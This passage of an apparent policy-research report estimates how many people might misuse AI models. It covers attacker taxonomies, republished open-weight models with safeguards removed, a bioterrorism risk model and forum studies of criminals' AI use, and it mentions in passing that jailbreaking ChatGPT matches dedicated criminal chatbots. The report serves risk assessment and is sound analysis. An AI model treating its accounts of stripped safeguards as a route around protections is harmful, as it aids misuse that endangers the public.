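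Two companies can therefore appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers, which makes their results impossible to compare. Zhang cites a warning from finance, where six agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social records chose different things to rate, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Zhang asks AI companies to describe the attacker in common terms before they run the test, even if they don't agree on which attackers to worry about.

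Most of the detailed descriptions come from companies known for closed models. Zhang observes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published any, although they have the least control over a model after its release. Meta and OpenAI, which have both released open-weight models, do describe attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, but these companies may have analysed their likely attackers privately. Z.ai has since published a framework with Concordia AI that divides the people who might misuse a model into groups, though less finely than Zhang does.

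### Six attributes and their tiers

Zhang proposes describing each imagined attacker by six attributes, with four or five tiers for each.

| Attribute | Tiers, from least to most capable |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | S1: prompts a model through an existing app. S2: runs a copy of the model. S3: builds tools and workflows around it. S4: changes its weights. S5: does things that are new to the field. |
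| Prior domain knowledge (skill in biology, hacking and so on, without AI) | P1: none. P2: knows the concepts and can follow a protocol. P3: has some specific expertise and can plan an approach. P4: does the work and fixes problems independently. P5: has intuitive mastery. |
| Organisational capacity | C1: one person or a cluster of two to four. C2: roughly four to 12 people with an informal leader. C3: 12 to 30 with defined roles. C4: 30 to 100 with a central command. C5: 100 or more, in an institution that keeps its knowledge when people leave. |
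| Operational infrastructure | I1: publicly available resources. I2: access to restricted ones, such as a university laboratory. I3: purpose-built facilities under the attacker's own control. I4: large facilities that can run for a long time. |
| Financial capacity | F1: under $1,000. F2: $1,000 to $50,000. F3: $50,000 to $1 million. F4: $1 million to $10 million. F5: over $10 million. |
| Time horizon | T1: under a day. T2: a day to a week. T3: a week to a month. T4: one to six months. T5: over six months. |

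The money tiers are based on what attackers have spent, in 2026 dollars. In a Norwegian study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all fell into the two lowest tiers. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on making the nerve agent sarin. There is little evidence at the top of the scale, and Zhang calls the highest tier preliminary.

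Zhang's data on time include 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates. About 5% took less than a day to plan and 98% took less than three years. The hacking data measure how long intruders stay inside a network before someone notices them, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources cover different phases of a crime. A hacker who spent two weeks inside a network may have spent months preparing to get in. Both sources also leave out people who considered an attack and gave up, and estimating how much effort deters people requires data on them.

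The tiers for domain knowledge are based partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. A person with little knowledge needs a model to fill the gaps, while an expert may need very little from it and can use it as a collaborator or to work faster. A model with a given score on a knowledge test can therefore give one person a large uplift and another almost none.

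### Two profiles

A teenager making a fake nude would rank near the bottom on every attribute, and a large state programme near the top. The attributes are more useful for describing people in between, who are often strong on one and weak on another. Zhang fills in two such profiles.

| Attribute | Radicalised researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S2: little experience beyond consumer apps | S3: reasonably fluent with AI tools |
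| Domain knowledge | P3: graduate training in microbiology | P2: limited knowledge of the targets |
| Organisation | C1: works alone | C2: five people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | I2: shares a university laboratory | I3: commercial hacking tools and rented infrastructure |
| Money | F1: under $1,000 | F3: $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | T4: one to six months | T2: a day to a week |

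The researcher and the criminals call for different tests, though both could be described as "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the biology, so an evaluator should test whether the model helps with planning and logistics, and should recruit participants with doctorates rather than undergraduates. The criminals' main gap is knowledge of their targets, so an evaluator should measure how much the model speeds up research on those targets. That test should run over several sessions, because the group would work that way.

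Two of the ratings are debatable. The researcher is rated S2 but has barely used more than consumer apps, which sounds like S1. The criminals are rated I3 but rent their infrastructure, while Zhang defines I3 as infrastructure the attacker controls, so that nobody else can cut off access. Changing either rating wouldn't affect an estimate much, but if the taxonomy's inventor can be off by a tier, companies that fill in profiles separately will probably disagree more. They could at least see where they disagree, which is hard when the only description is "moderately capable".

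### What the profiles leave out

Apart from the labels at the top, the table of profiles does not include what these people want. The six ratings for the researcher would also fit plenty of graduate students who share a laboratory, have no money and are in the middle of a six-month project. Zhang left out motive by design, because the taxonomy was meant to classify the capacities that would help someone do harm with AI. It also does not estimate how many people fit each profile.

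An estimate needs both N, the number of people who fit a profile, and m, the fraction of them who would attempt an attack in a given year. Suppose 50,000 people in the world fit the researcher's profile. If one in a million of them would attempt an attack in a given year, the expected rate is one attempt every 20 years. If one in 10,000 would, it is five attempts a year. Both rates are consistent with every rating in the table, so a developer could fill in the profile perfectly and still not know how many attempts to expect. The profile defines the group that N counts, but the developer has to estimate N from a source such as employment or enrolment figures, and m from evidence about motive.

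Motive also affects other parts of the formula. A group that wants money will probably drop a scheme when something else pays better, while someone with a grievance may carry on at a loss. Motive determines which harm people try to cause, and so how much damage they do if they succeed. It also partly determines their time horizon. Most people could in principle spend six months on a crime, but whether they would depends on how badly they want to commit it and how hard it is.

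Using all six attributes in full would also produce too many groups. Five attributes with five tiers and one with four give 12,500 possible profiles, and nobody could estimate the number of people in each. It seems more workable to start with one crime and one motive, then split the group only where that would change the estimate a lot. For a biological attack, domain knowledge and laboratory access probably matter most. For fake nudes, it may be enough to separate people who can run an image model from people who can only use somebody else's app.

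### When one group does the work for everyone else

In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues divide users more coarsely, into four types. Ordinary users do not modify the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single server with public software. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build it into larger systems that carry out tasks. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to those of the team that made the model.

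Tse and colleagues warn that the interaction between the types matters more than any one of them, so adding up separate misuse estimates for each type could be misleading. Once a professional team or a well-resourced actor has republished a model without its safeguards, ordinary users no longer need the skill to remove them.

Publishing a version of the model with its safeguards removed can greatly increase N. Suppose a million people could run a small model, but only 10,000 of them could remove its safeguards, and one in 10,000 people in either group would use it for a crime that the safeguards block. Publishing a modified version would raise N from 10,000 to a million, and the number of people who misuse the model from one to 100.

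Harm won't necessarily rise a hundredfold, because the 99 newcomers may be worse at the rest of the crime. If each of their attempts is a fifth as likely to succeed as the original offender's, the number of successes rises about 21-fold. N also hardly changes if the safeguards were never the main obstacle. For example, if someone has no laboratory and can't grow a virus, downloading a model that refuses fewer requests won't change that.

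People do publish many modified versions, and a fairly small number of producers supply everyone else. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 models on Hugging Face from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced the uncompressed models, and three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) studied 8,608 modified models, and the most prolific 5% of producers made 60% of them.

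The supply of modified models has also grown quickly. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face modified with one popular technique, compared with about 600 in 2024. Until late 2025, removing safeguards took a working knowledge of a model's internals. Then a free tool automated it, and according to 10a Labs, output rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338. The tool also complicates Zhang's tiers for technical sophistication, which put changing a model's weights at S4, the expert level, because somebody who is otherwise at S2 can now do it.

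Alibaba is among the developers that publish the least about attackers, yet according to 10a Labs, its Qwen models account for roughly 30% of all the modified repositories.

For a new release, then, N should usually include everyone who could use a modified version, even if nobody has made one yet. Tse and colleagues advise developers to publish weights without restrictions only if the risk from likely modified versions is also acceptable. They also suggest that open-weight models may need lower danger thresholds than closed ones, because a release reaches all four types of user at once and the developer can't exclude any of them.

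### What counts of modified models can't show

None of these figures measures the number of users, let alone criminals, because a repository might have a million downloads or none. People can also have good reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. Experts quoted by WYSU mention cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks, and some people just find refusals annoying.

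Software built on the modified models gives a slightly better idea of what people do with them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such a model. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and the most common type was a general chatbot. A language model sorted the applications, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. Even if the 25% is right, using it as m would be a serious mistake, because it is a share of applications, and one malicious application may have thousands of users or only the person who wrote it.

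The number of applications began to climb in mid-2025, at about the time a popular service made modified models much easier to install and months before the automated tool appeared. It did not simply follow the number of modified models. Convenience may therefore be a better guide to N than the number of models available, because the hundredth modified version of a model probably adds few new users, while an easy installer can add many.

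Modified models don't always comply, either. According to 10a Labs, Sokhansanj found that they answered 74% of unsafe requests. Refusals would frustrate some users, but those users could try another version.

### Whether large models are out of reach

But Tse and colleagues also expect the misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. If they are right, N for the most dangerous models is much smaller than the number of people with a laptop.

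Most of the modified models that 10a Labs found were not very large. The most common size, at 41% of entries, was three to eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or graphics card. GLM-5.3 is far too big for either. This is some evidence that the people with the easiest access will often have the weaker models, so an analyst shouldn't assume that everyone who can run a small model can also use the abilities of a large one.

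But the remark treats expertise and hardware as one obstacle. Once someone republishes a modified model, other people largely don't need the expertise to modify it themselves. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks (Stokel-Walker, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026), so someone had modified and published one of the largest open models within about six weeks of its release. Other modified versions of GLM-5.3 were still on the site in November, and the maker of one claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

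Hardware is a more lasting obstacle, but only for people who have to run the model themselves. Suppose the model in the earlier example were so large that only 50,000 of the million people could run it, on their own machines or rented ones. With a modified version available and the same m, five people would misuse it instead of 100. If somebody offered the modified version through a website or a chat app, N would return to a million. Such services already exist for other models. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to uncensored models over the internet, and found 110 applications that referred to the messaging service Telegram, where a user needs no technical skill.

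A host could monitor these users, but one that advertises having no restrictions may not want to. A model's large size is a good reason to expect fewer misusers in the first weeks after its release, but a weaker reason to expect few a year later, when other people may be running the model for anyone who asks.

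## Estimating offenders when the crime is very rare: mass-casualty attacks

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so researchers cannot estimate the offender base rate for that crime by counting offenders. An estimate for the profile of the radicalised researcher requires knowing how many people fit the profile and what share of them would act in a given year, and police records contain neither number. Righetti (2025) estimates both in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, then calculates how the yearly chance of an epidemic would change if AI made more people able to cause one.

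The study, written for the research non-profit GovAI, covers epidemics started by lone attackers. It defines a lone attacker as an individual or a group of up to five people who take no orders from a terrorist organisation or a state, and an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. These definitions exclude Aum Shinrikyo, which had too many members, and the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people with a bacterium that doesn't spread from person to person. Righetti chose epidemics because few other biological attacks could kill on such a scale. Biological terrorism killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019.

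### Six parameters and three groups

Righetti's model multiplies six quantities, which closely match the factors in the formula for yearly harm. It has no term for a, the number of attempts per attacker.

| Righetti's parameter | Meaning | Factor in the formula | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | People with a given education who can afford the equipment | N | Good data |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Part of p | Experts disagree |
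| Operational success | Share of those who would also get past real-world obstacles, including the police | Part of p | No direct data |
| Radicalisation | Share who would seriously try in a given year | m | Experts disagree, though governments may hold private data |
| Escalation | Chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | Part of p | No public estimates |
| Damage | Deaths if it does | h | Records of natural pandemics |

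The first four parameters vary with education. Righetti counts about 150,000 people worldwide with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. All of them could find at least $10,000 for equipment. The figures for the last two groups could be too high or too low by a factor of two, a small error compared with those in the rest of the model.

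The model treats each group separately, so Righetti has to estimate intent for each one. Intent is among the parameters with the weakest evidence.

### Four ways to estimate intent

In this model, a person has intent if they would put at least a month of serious effort into making such a weapon in a given year. Righetti leaves out others who might tell a pollster that a pandemic would be good for the planet, including those who might press a button to start one if somebody handed it to them.

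Past plots are the most obvious reference class, meaning the comparable events used to estimate how often a rarer one happens. The University of Maryland keeps a database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It lists 581 attempts, 263 of them successful. In 48 cases, an individual acting alone pursued a biological agent, and in 13 of these the agent was not a toxin. About half of the people whose education Righetti could establish had at least an undergraduate degree. Applying that share to the 13 cases gives roughly 6.5 cases among 21 million science graduates over 30 years, or about 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year.

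The figure could be too high, because most of those 13 people may never have wanted an epidemic, or too low, because databases miss plots. Righetti assumes that these errors roughly cancel out. For a stricter count, Rose Hadshar considered whether each organisation in a set of historical cases would have pursued a pandemic agent if it could have. Hadshar found the equivalent of about 2.5 science graduates between 1970 and 2024, or 0.002 per million per year.

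There is far more data on other kinds of extreme violence. About 0.3 per million airline pilots deliberately crash their planes each year. Mass shootings in the United States come to about 0.08 per million adults per year, or 0.015 counting only those in public places. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than any of these, but also suspects that the records miss many attempts at it. As a compromise, Righetti assumes that it is about as common as publicly known plots to kill an American president, which Righetti puts at about 0.1 per million people per year.

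That figure looks like a mistake. The main text divides 32 assassination plots by 400 million person-years. The appendix divides them by about 14 billion person-years, the total for the whole adult population since the Second World War, and gets one plot per 400 million person-years. The appendix is right, so the comparison supports a rate of about 0.0025 plots per million person-years, roughly 40 times lower than the main text's figure.

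A third method starts from what people believe. Righetti used the sizes of online communities to estimate that about 450,000 Americans hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmental views that could in principle justify causing an epidemic. Between 2% and 8% of them might support a violent version, with some allowance for the chance that extreme views attract more extremists. After looking at American jihadists, the American far right and British environmental protesters, Righetti estimated that between one in 600,000 and one in 6,000 supporters of violence act on their views each year. Righetti then guessed that 10% to 50% of those who act would choose a pandemic. The result is between 0.00002 and 0.01 attempts per million people per year. Righetti treats this as a lower bound because it leaves out people with other ideologies or with none. Every step involves a good deal of guesswork,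 and the online communities include people who are joking.

Finally, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting events) what share of biology experts and of non-experts would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon. The typical answer was about one in 100,000 for experts and one in ten million for non-experts. The answers varied widely, and two implied a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 150 plotters a year among the biology PhDs alone. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question and treats the survey as an upper bound.

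| Method | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | About 0.01 | Estimate for science graduates |
| Other violence | About 0.1 (0.0025 in the appendix) | Estimate for people in general |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Expert survey | 1 to 100 for biology PhDs, 0.01 to 100 for science graduates | Upper bound |

From this evidence, Righetti estimated 0.3 attempts per million people per year for biology PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. Righetti thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value is between 0.03 and 3 for the PhDs, and between 0.003 and 0.3 for each of the other two groups.

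The PhDs' rate is ten times the graduates' because people who know the field are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work. The survey's respondents also thought PhDs were much more likely to try. The graduates' rate of 0.03 is between 0.01 and 0.1, but it is higher than both reference classes once the assassination figure is corrected. The appendix's best guess, which averages the methods based on incidents and beliefs, is 0.001, 30 times lower than the value in the model.

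### The baseline calculation

Anyone can check the baseline by multiplying the central values from the tables in the body of Righetti's study.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Attempts per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
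| Expected attacks per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

The last row adds up to 0.0077 attacks a year, or one every 130 years. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.15%. Righetti gets the same figure from a Monte Carlo simulation, with a 90% interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. The simulation's estimate of the number of capable people is 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000), slightly below the 97,500 in the table, because multiplying the medians of skewed distributions doesn't usually give the median of their product.

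Calculating from Righetti's summary table gives a different answer. The table labels the operational success rates as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which is the opposite of what they mean. Taken literally, the label would imply well over 200,000 capable people. The summary also rounds the laboratory success rate for everyone else up from 0.05% to 0.1%, and the graduates' operational success rate from 26% to 33%.

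Biology PhDs are a fifth of the capable people in this calculation, but they account for about three quarters of the expected attacks. The baseline therefore depends mostly on the intent of these 150,000 people. The evidence about their intent is a handful of cases and a survey that Righetti doesn't fully trust.

The number of capable people is also in dispute. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials, which is within Righetti's interval but near the bottom.

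Righetti estimates that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. His simulation's median for expected deaths is about 2,000 a year, with an interval of 146 to 35,000. The mean is more appropriate for a decision that depends on average harm, and it is higher than the median because the high values in the simulation are much further from the median than the low ones. If the distribution is roughly lognormal (symmetrical on a scale where each step multiplies the value by the same amount), the mean is about four times the median.

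### From a capability test to a yearly probability

In Righetti's main AI scenario, a randomised trial finds that a new AI system helps an extra ten in every 100 science graduates make a known virus in a laboratory within three months. A panel of national security experts also rates the attack plans people write with the system's help as "satisfactory". The scenario assumes no new safeguards in response.

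Righetti enters the trial result directly into the model, raising graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%. Righetti then makes adjustments for effects that the trial wouldn't have measured, doubling PhDs' laboratory success and raising everyone else's to 1%. Intent also doubles among graduates and everyone else, because more people may try something that they expect to work. Operational success stays the same because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would offset the lower average talent of the people it makes newly capable.

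| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Capable people | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| Attempts per million per year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0117 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 |

These values give one attack every 18 years and a 1.1% yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti's simulation gives 981,000 capable people and a 1.05% chance (interval 0.15% to 12.75%). Expected deaths rise to about 14,000 a year. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the probability grows only sevenfold, because most of the added people belong to groups with less intent than the PhDs.

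Nearly half of the increase comes from doubling intent. Without that change, the same calculation gives a yearly chance of about 0.7%. Righetti has a plausible reason for the doubling but no data on its size, and no laboratory trial could supply any. The trial would also keep its volunteers at work for three months, while many real attackers would give up sooner.

The graduates' intent matters much more in the AI scenario than in the baseline. Suppose the rates for graduates and everyone else were 30 times lower, in line with the appendix's best guess, and the PhDs' rate stayed the same. The baseline risk would fall only from 0.15% to 0.12%, but the risk in the AI scenario would fall from 1.1% to about 0.26%. AI would then roughly double the risk instead of multiplying it by seven.

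Righetti's figures describe the risk before mitigation, so they are more relevant to open-weight models than to closed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Many such safeguards would not work after an open release. However, the increase from 0.15% to 1% is the effect of AI in general reaching this level, not the marginal risk of releasing one model.

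### What the reviewers thought

Righetti paid six specialists $1,000 each and five superforecasters $400 each to read a draft and enter their own values. Their median estimates were somewhat lower than Righetti's. The median yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% in the baseline and 0.6% in the AI scenario, and the median expected deaths were 2,000 and 8,000 a year.

The specialists differed from Righetti mainly over how many people AI would make capable. Their median estimate rose from 75,000 to 350,000 in the AI scenario, which is about a third of Righetti's figure. The superforecasters estimated higher intent than Righetti did. Their interval for science graduates, 0.01 to 1 per million, is about three times Righetti's at both ends.

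This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers before giving their own. Some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. Their uncertainty also grew with each step from education statistics to real-world harm. The typical reviewer's interval covered about one order of magnitude for the number of actors, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

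### Plots that nobody records

Police may stop a plot without publicising it, and a plotter who gives up may never come to their attention. American state and local authorities don't have to report foiled ideological crimes to the federal government. Ricin, a plant toxin that has attracted many amateurs, shows how much public cases could undercount would-be attackers. There have been about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year really intend to use it, which is over 30 times the public rate.

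Multiplying Righetti's intent rates by 30 would raise the baseline chance of an epidemic to nearly 5% a year, but it would count some missing plots twice. If the chosen rates also apply to people who lack the ability, they imply that two or three people a year spend at least a month trying to make an epidemic weapon, nearly all without success, or about 85 people over the 32 years from 1993 to 2024. The Maryland database lists 13 lone individuals who pursued biological agents other than toxins in that period, and not all of them wanted an epidemic. So the rates already imply that at least five in six attempts are missing from the records.

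Ricin may also be a poor guide to epidemic weapons. People seek it to poison a spouse or a politician, and it requires much less skill. The experts' figure is good evidence that public records miss many plots, but it doesn't show how many people want to kill at random on a huge scale. Intelligence agencies could narrow the range with private data, though they may also miss people who work alone and tell nobody.

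### Waves and imitation

An average over 30 years can hide large swings. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s, and about half of the attackers had no connection to a group. News coverage can prompt imitation, as some studies have found for suicides and public shootings. A single successful biological attack, or even a well-publicised failure, might lead others to try. But the Covid-19 pandemic does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or Islamic State, although a lone attacker might react differently.

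Two papers consider where a new wave could come from. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more conflict outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, especially biological terrorism. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, examines the record of anti-AI violence to ask whether fear of AI might itself motivate attacks. Neither possibility would show up in a long-run average until after it had happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, and propose that analysts systematically write and refine catastrophic scenarios before assigning probabilities. This might reveal motives missing from databases, but analysts would still have to guess how common those motives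 are.

Waves are a particular problem for open-weight models, because a developer that released the weights during a quiet period can't tighten the safeguards when a new movement starts praising biological attacks.

### When skill and intent go together

Righetti's higher rate for biology PhDs reflects a link between skill and intent. Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, was an anthrax researcher, so expertise doesn't guarantee good intentions. But one suspect is very weak evidence for a tenfold difference between groups, and most experts in dangerous diseases spend their careers trying to prevent them.

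The link matters more if AI raises ability and intent together. Righetti tested this for science graduates by changing each parameter alone and then both together. Raising their laboratory success to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share with intent to one per million left them below 33,000. Making both changes raised expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

An intent rate of one per million is more than 30 times Righetti's central estimate, so the combined result is an extreme case. Righetti links intent to ability only by doubling intent in the AI scenario, and suggests that future work could connect the two formally.

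### The record of expert forecasts

When data are this scarce, analysts must rely on expert judgement, which has a mixed record on terrorism. In a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack somewhere in the world within five years at 50%. There was no nuclear or mass-casualty biological attack in that period, but insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so whether the forecast failed depends partly on what counts as an attack. Either way, one outcome is weak evidence of whether a 50% forecast was accurate.

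This difficulty is much greater for Righetti's estimate. If the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, there is a 99% chance that none will occur in the next seven years. If the true chance is ten times higher, there is still about a 90% chance that none will occur, so experts could be wrong for a long time without finding out. Specialists can also reach very different answers with similar models, as Matthew Bunn and John Mueller did for nuclear terrorism.

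Forecasts of intermediate events would be easier to check. For example, experts could predict the results of a laboratory trial or the number of people charged with seeking biological agents. These forecasts would not validate the final probability, but they could show which experts' estimates of its inputs deserve more weight.

### Two readings of a low base rate

One reading of the historical record is that very few terrorists want to kill as many people as possible. Most want publicity, recruits or political concessions, and a disease that spreads would also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. Bombs and guns are also easier to use, and terrorists often prefer familiar methods.

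Recent accounts of how terrorists use AI mostly fit this reading. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and lists propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI in its combat and daily operations. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) recommends that AI companies treat conventional terrorist threats about as seriously as CBRN ones. If that is right, a developer that studies only pandemics could overlook the attacks its model is most likely to assist.

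The other reading is that intent can be extremely rare and still dangerous once enough people are capable. At Righetti's baseline rate for graduates, each additional million capable people would add about one attack every 33 years. If each attack had a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, that would add 0.6 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, even if nobody became more willing to try. The appendix's rate of 0.001 per million could also be called rare, but at that rate the same million people would add only one attack every 1,000 years.

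Mass-casualty attacks have also been rare partly because they were difficult. Experts told Righetti that members of Aum Shinrikyo, or the mail bomber Ted Kaczynski, might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been accessible to them. Some online communities openly discuss using disease to reduce the human population. Lone attackers may be less deterred than organisations, because they have no supporters whom an epidemic could kill. We can't tell from the historical rate how many such people decided against causing an epidemic because it seemed impossible, and a more capable model might lead them to try.

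The first reading is well supported for established terrorist groups, which have constituencies to protect and a long record of choosing simpler weapons. It is less well supported for lone individuals with unusual beliefs, about whom there is little evidence either way. Both readings fit Righetti's baseline, but they differ on how much intent would grow as the attack became easier. Righetti's AI scenario doubles intent without data to support the increase.

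Studies of AI models have not resolved this. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues called for research on the whole chain from intention to release, because existing tests of language models covered only information and planning. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote that review, also co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. It starts from an imagined major cyber, biological or chemical attack and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, describes it as a warning that companies must act now.

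The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. The predictions can't replace an estimate of how often people will attempt one, but they can help test the estimate's assumptions, such as who the attacker will be and which safeguards will fail. Researchers can score them only after a major attack. A rise in failed or abandoned biological plots as more capable models spread would be an earlier sign that intent grows with ability. With open-weight models, investigators would have to find these plots without logs from the developer.

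## Estimating offenders when the crime is common: cybercrime, fraud and sexual images

Hardly anyone has ever tried to start an epidemic, so Righetti had to infer from sparse evidence how many people might. By contrast, many people already commit fraud, hack computers or make fake sexual images. Many victims notice these crimes, and some offenders discuss their methods on forums that researchers can read. An analyst can therefore start with a large and partly visible group of offenders, then estimate how many of them would adopt a new model and how much more harm each adopter would do with it.

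Suppose 10,000 fraudsters each succeed 20 times a year. If one in ten adopts a new model and succeeds 25% more often as a result, the model adds 5,000 frauds a year. It would add the same number by drawing in 500 newcomers who each succeed ten times. Either way, the yearly total rises from 200,000 to 205,000. That 2.5% rise could easily be lost in ordinary variation from year to year, so the model's contribution is much harder to observe than the crime itself. Even if the rise were visible, we couldn't tell from the total whether it came from existing offenders or new ones.

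### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | People who say they have been victims | How many offenders there were, whether they used AI, and victims who never found out |
| Self-report surveys | People who admit to an offence | People who lie or whom the survey doesn't reach, such as professional criminals abroad |
| Police data | Crimes that victims report and offenders whom the police catch | Unreported crimes, and usually the tools the offender used |
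| Forum posts | What some offenders tell each other | Offenders who work in private, and whether anyone does what they describe |
| Downloads | How often someone fetched a file | How many people did so, why, and everyone who uses the model through an app |
| Exposed servers | Computers running a model that outsiders can reach | Models on private machines, and who uses the exposed ones for what |

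None of these measures reliably records both who committed the crime and what tool they used. The number of victims can also rise while the number of offenders falls, because one fraudster can cheat thousands of people. Someone who falls for a well-written phishing email cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone whether the model's weights were public.

Self-report surveys come closest to measuring m, the share of people who offend, but they work much better for common offences than for rare ones. If one respondent in 200 ticks the wrong box, the survey result will be 0.5% even if nobody has committed the crime. That error would ruin an estimate of bioterrorism but is tolerable for an offence that 2% of people commit.

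Security companies often have the best data because they see attacks on their customers, but they also profit when the threat looks large. Universities can also publish exaggerated figures. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) describes a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that claimed 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled. (Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Experienced security professionals quickly debunked the claim.

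### What offenders tell each other

The broadest study of criminals' uptake of AI is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Their search terms included "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means getting a model to write software from plain-language requests. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025, and sorted them by topic with software. Two researchers then analysed about 3,200 of the threads, and one of the two read more than 20,000 further discussions.

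Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in AI, but it had not changed hacking much. People who could already program used chatbots to save time on ordinary coding, much as they had used search engines and crib sheets before. Beginners gained little, because they couldn't spot the model's mistakes and could get ready-made attack scripts anyway. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability.

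Forum members also seemed disappointed by "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as built for crime. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot. It ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model, and they said that anyone could use the same model or get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

Forum members had adopted AI in schemes that already relied on high volume and earned little per attempt. They used it to fill spam websites with text for advertising revenue, to run social media bots, and to chat with the targets of romance scams. Some generated and sold e-books. Small schemes like these often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work.

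More attempts did not always mean more income. Romance scammers complained that potential victims had grown wary of automated messages, or had started talking to chatbots instead. People who ran spam websites were losing visitors to Google's AI summaries and responded by producing more pages. In the formula for yearly harm, a (attempts per offender) can go up while p (the chance that an attempt succeeds) goes down.

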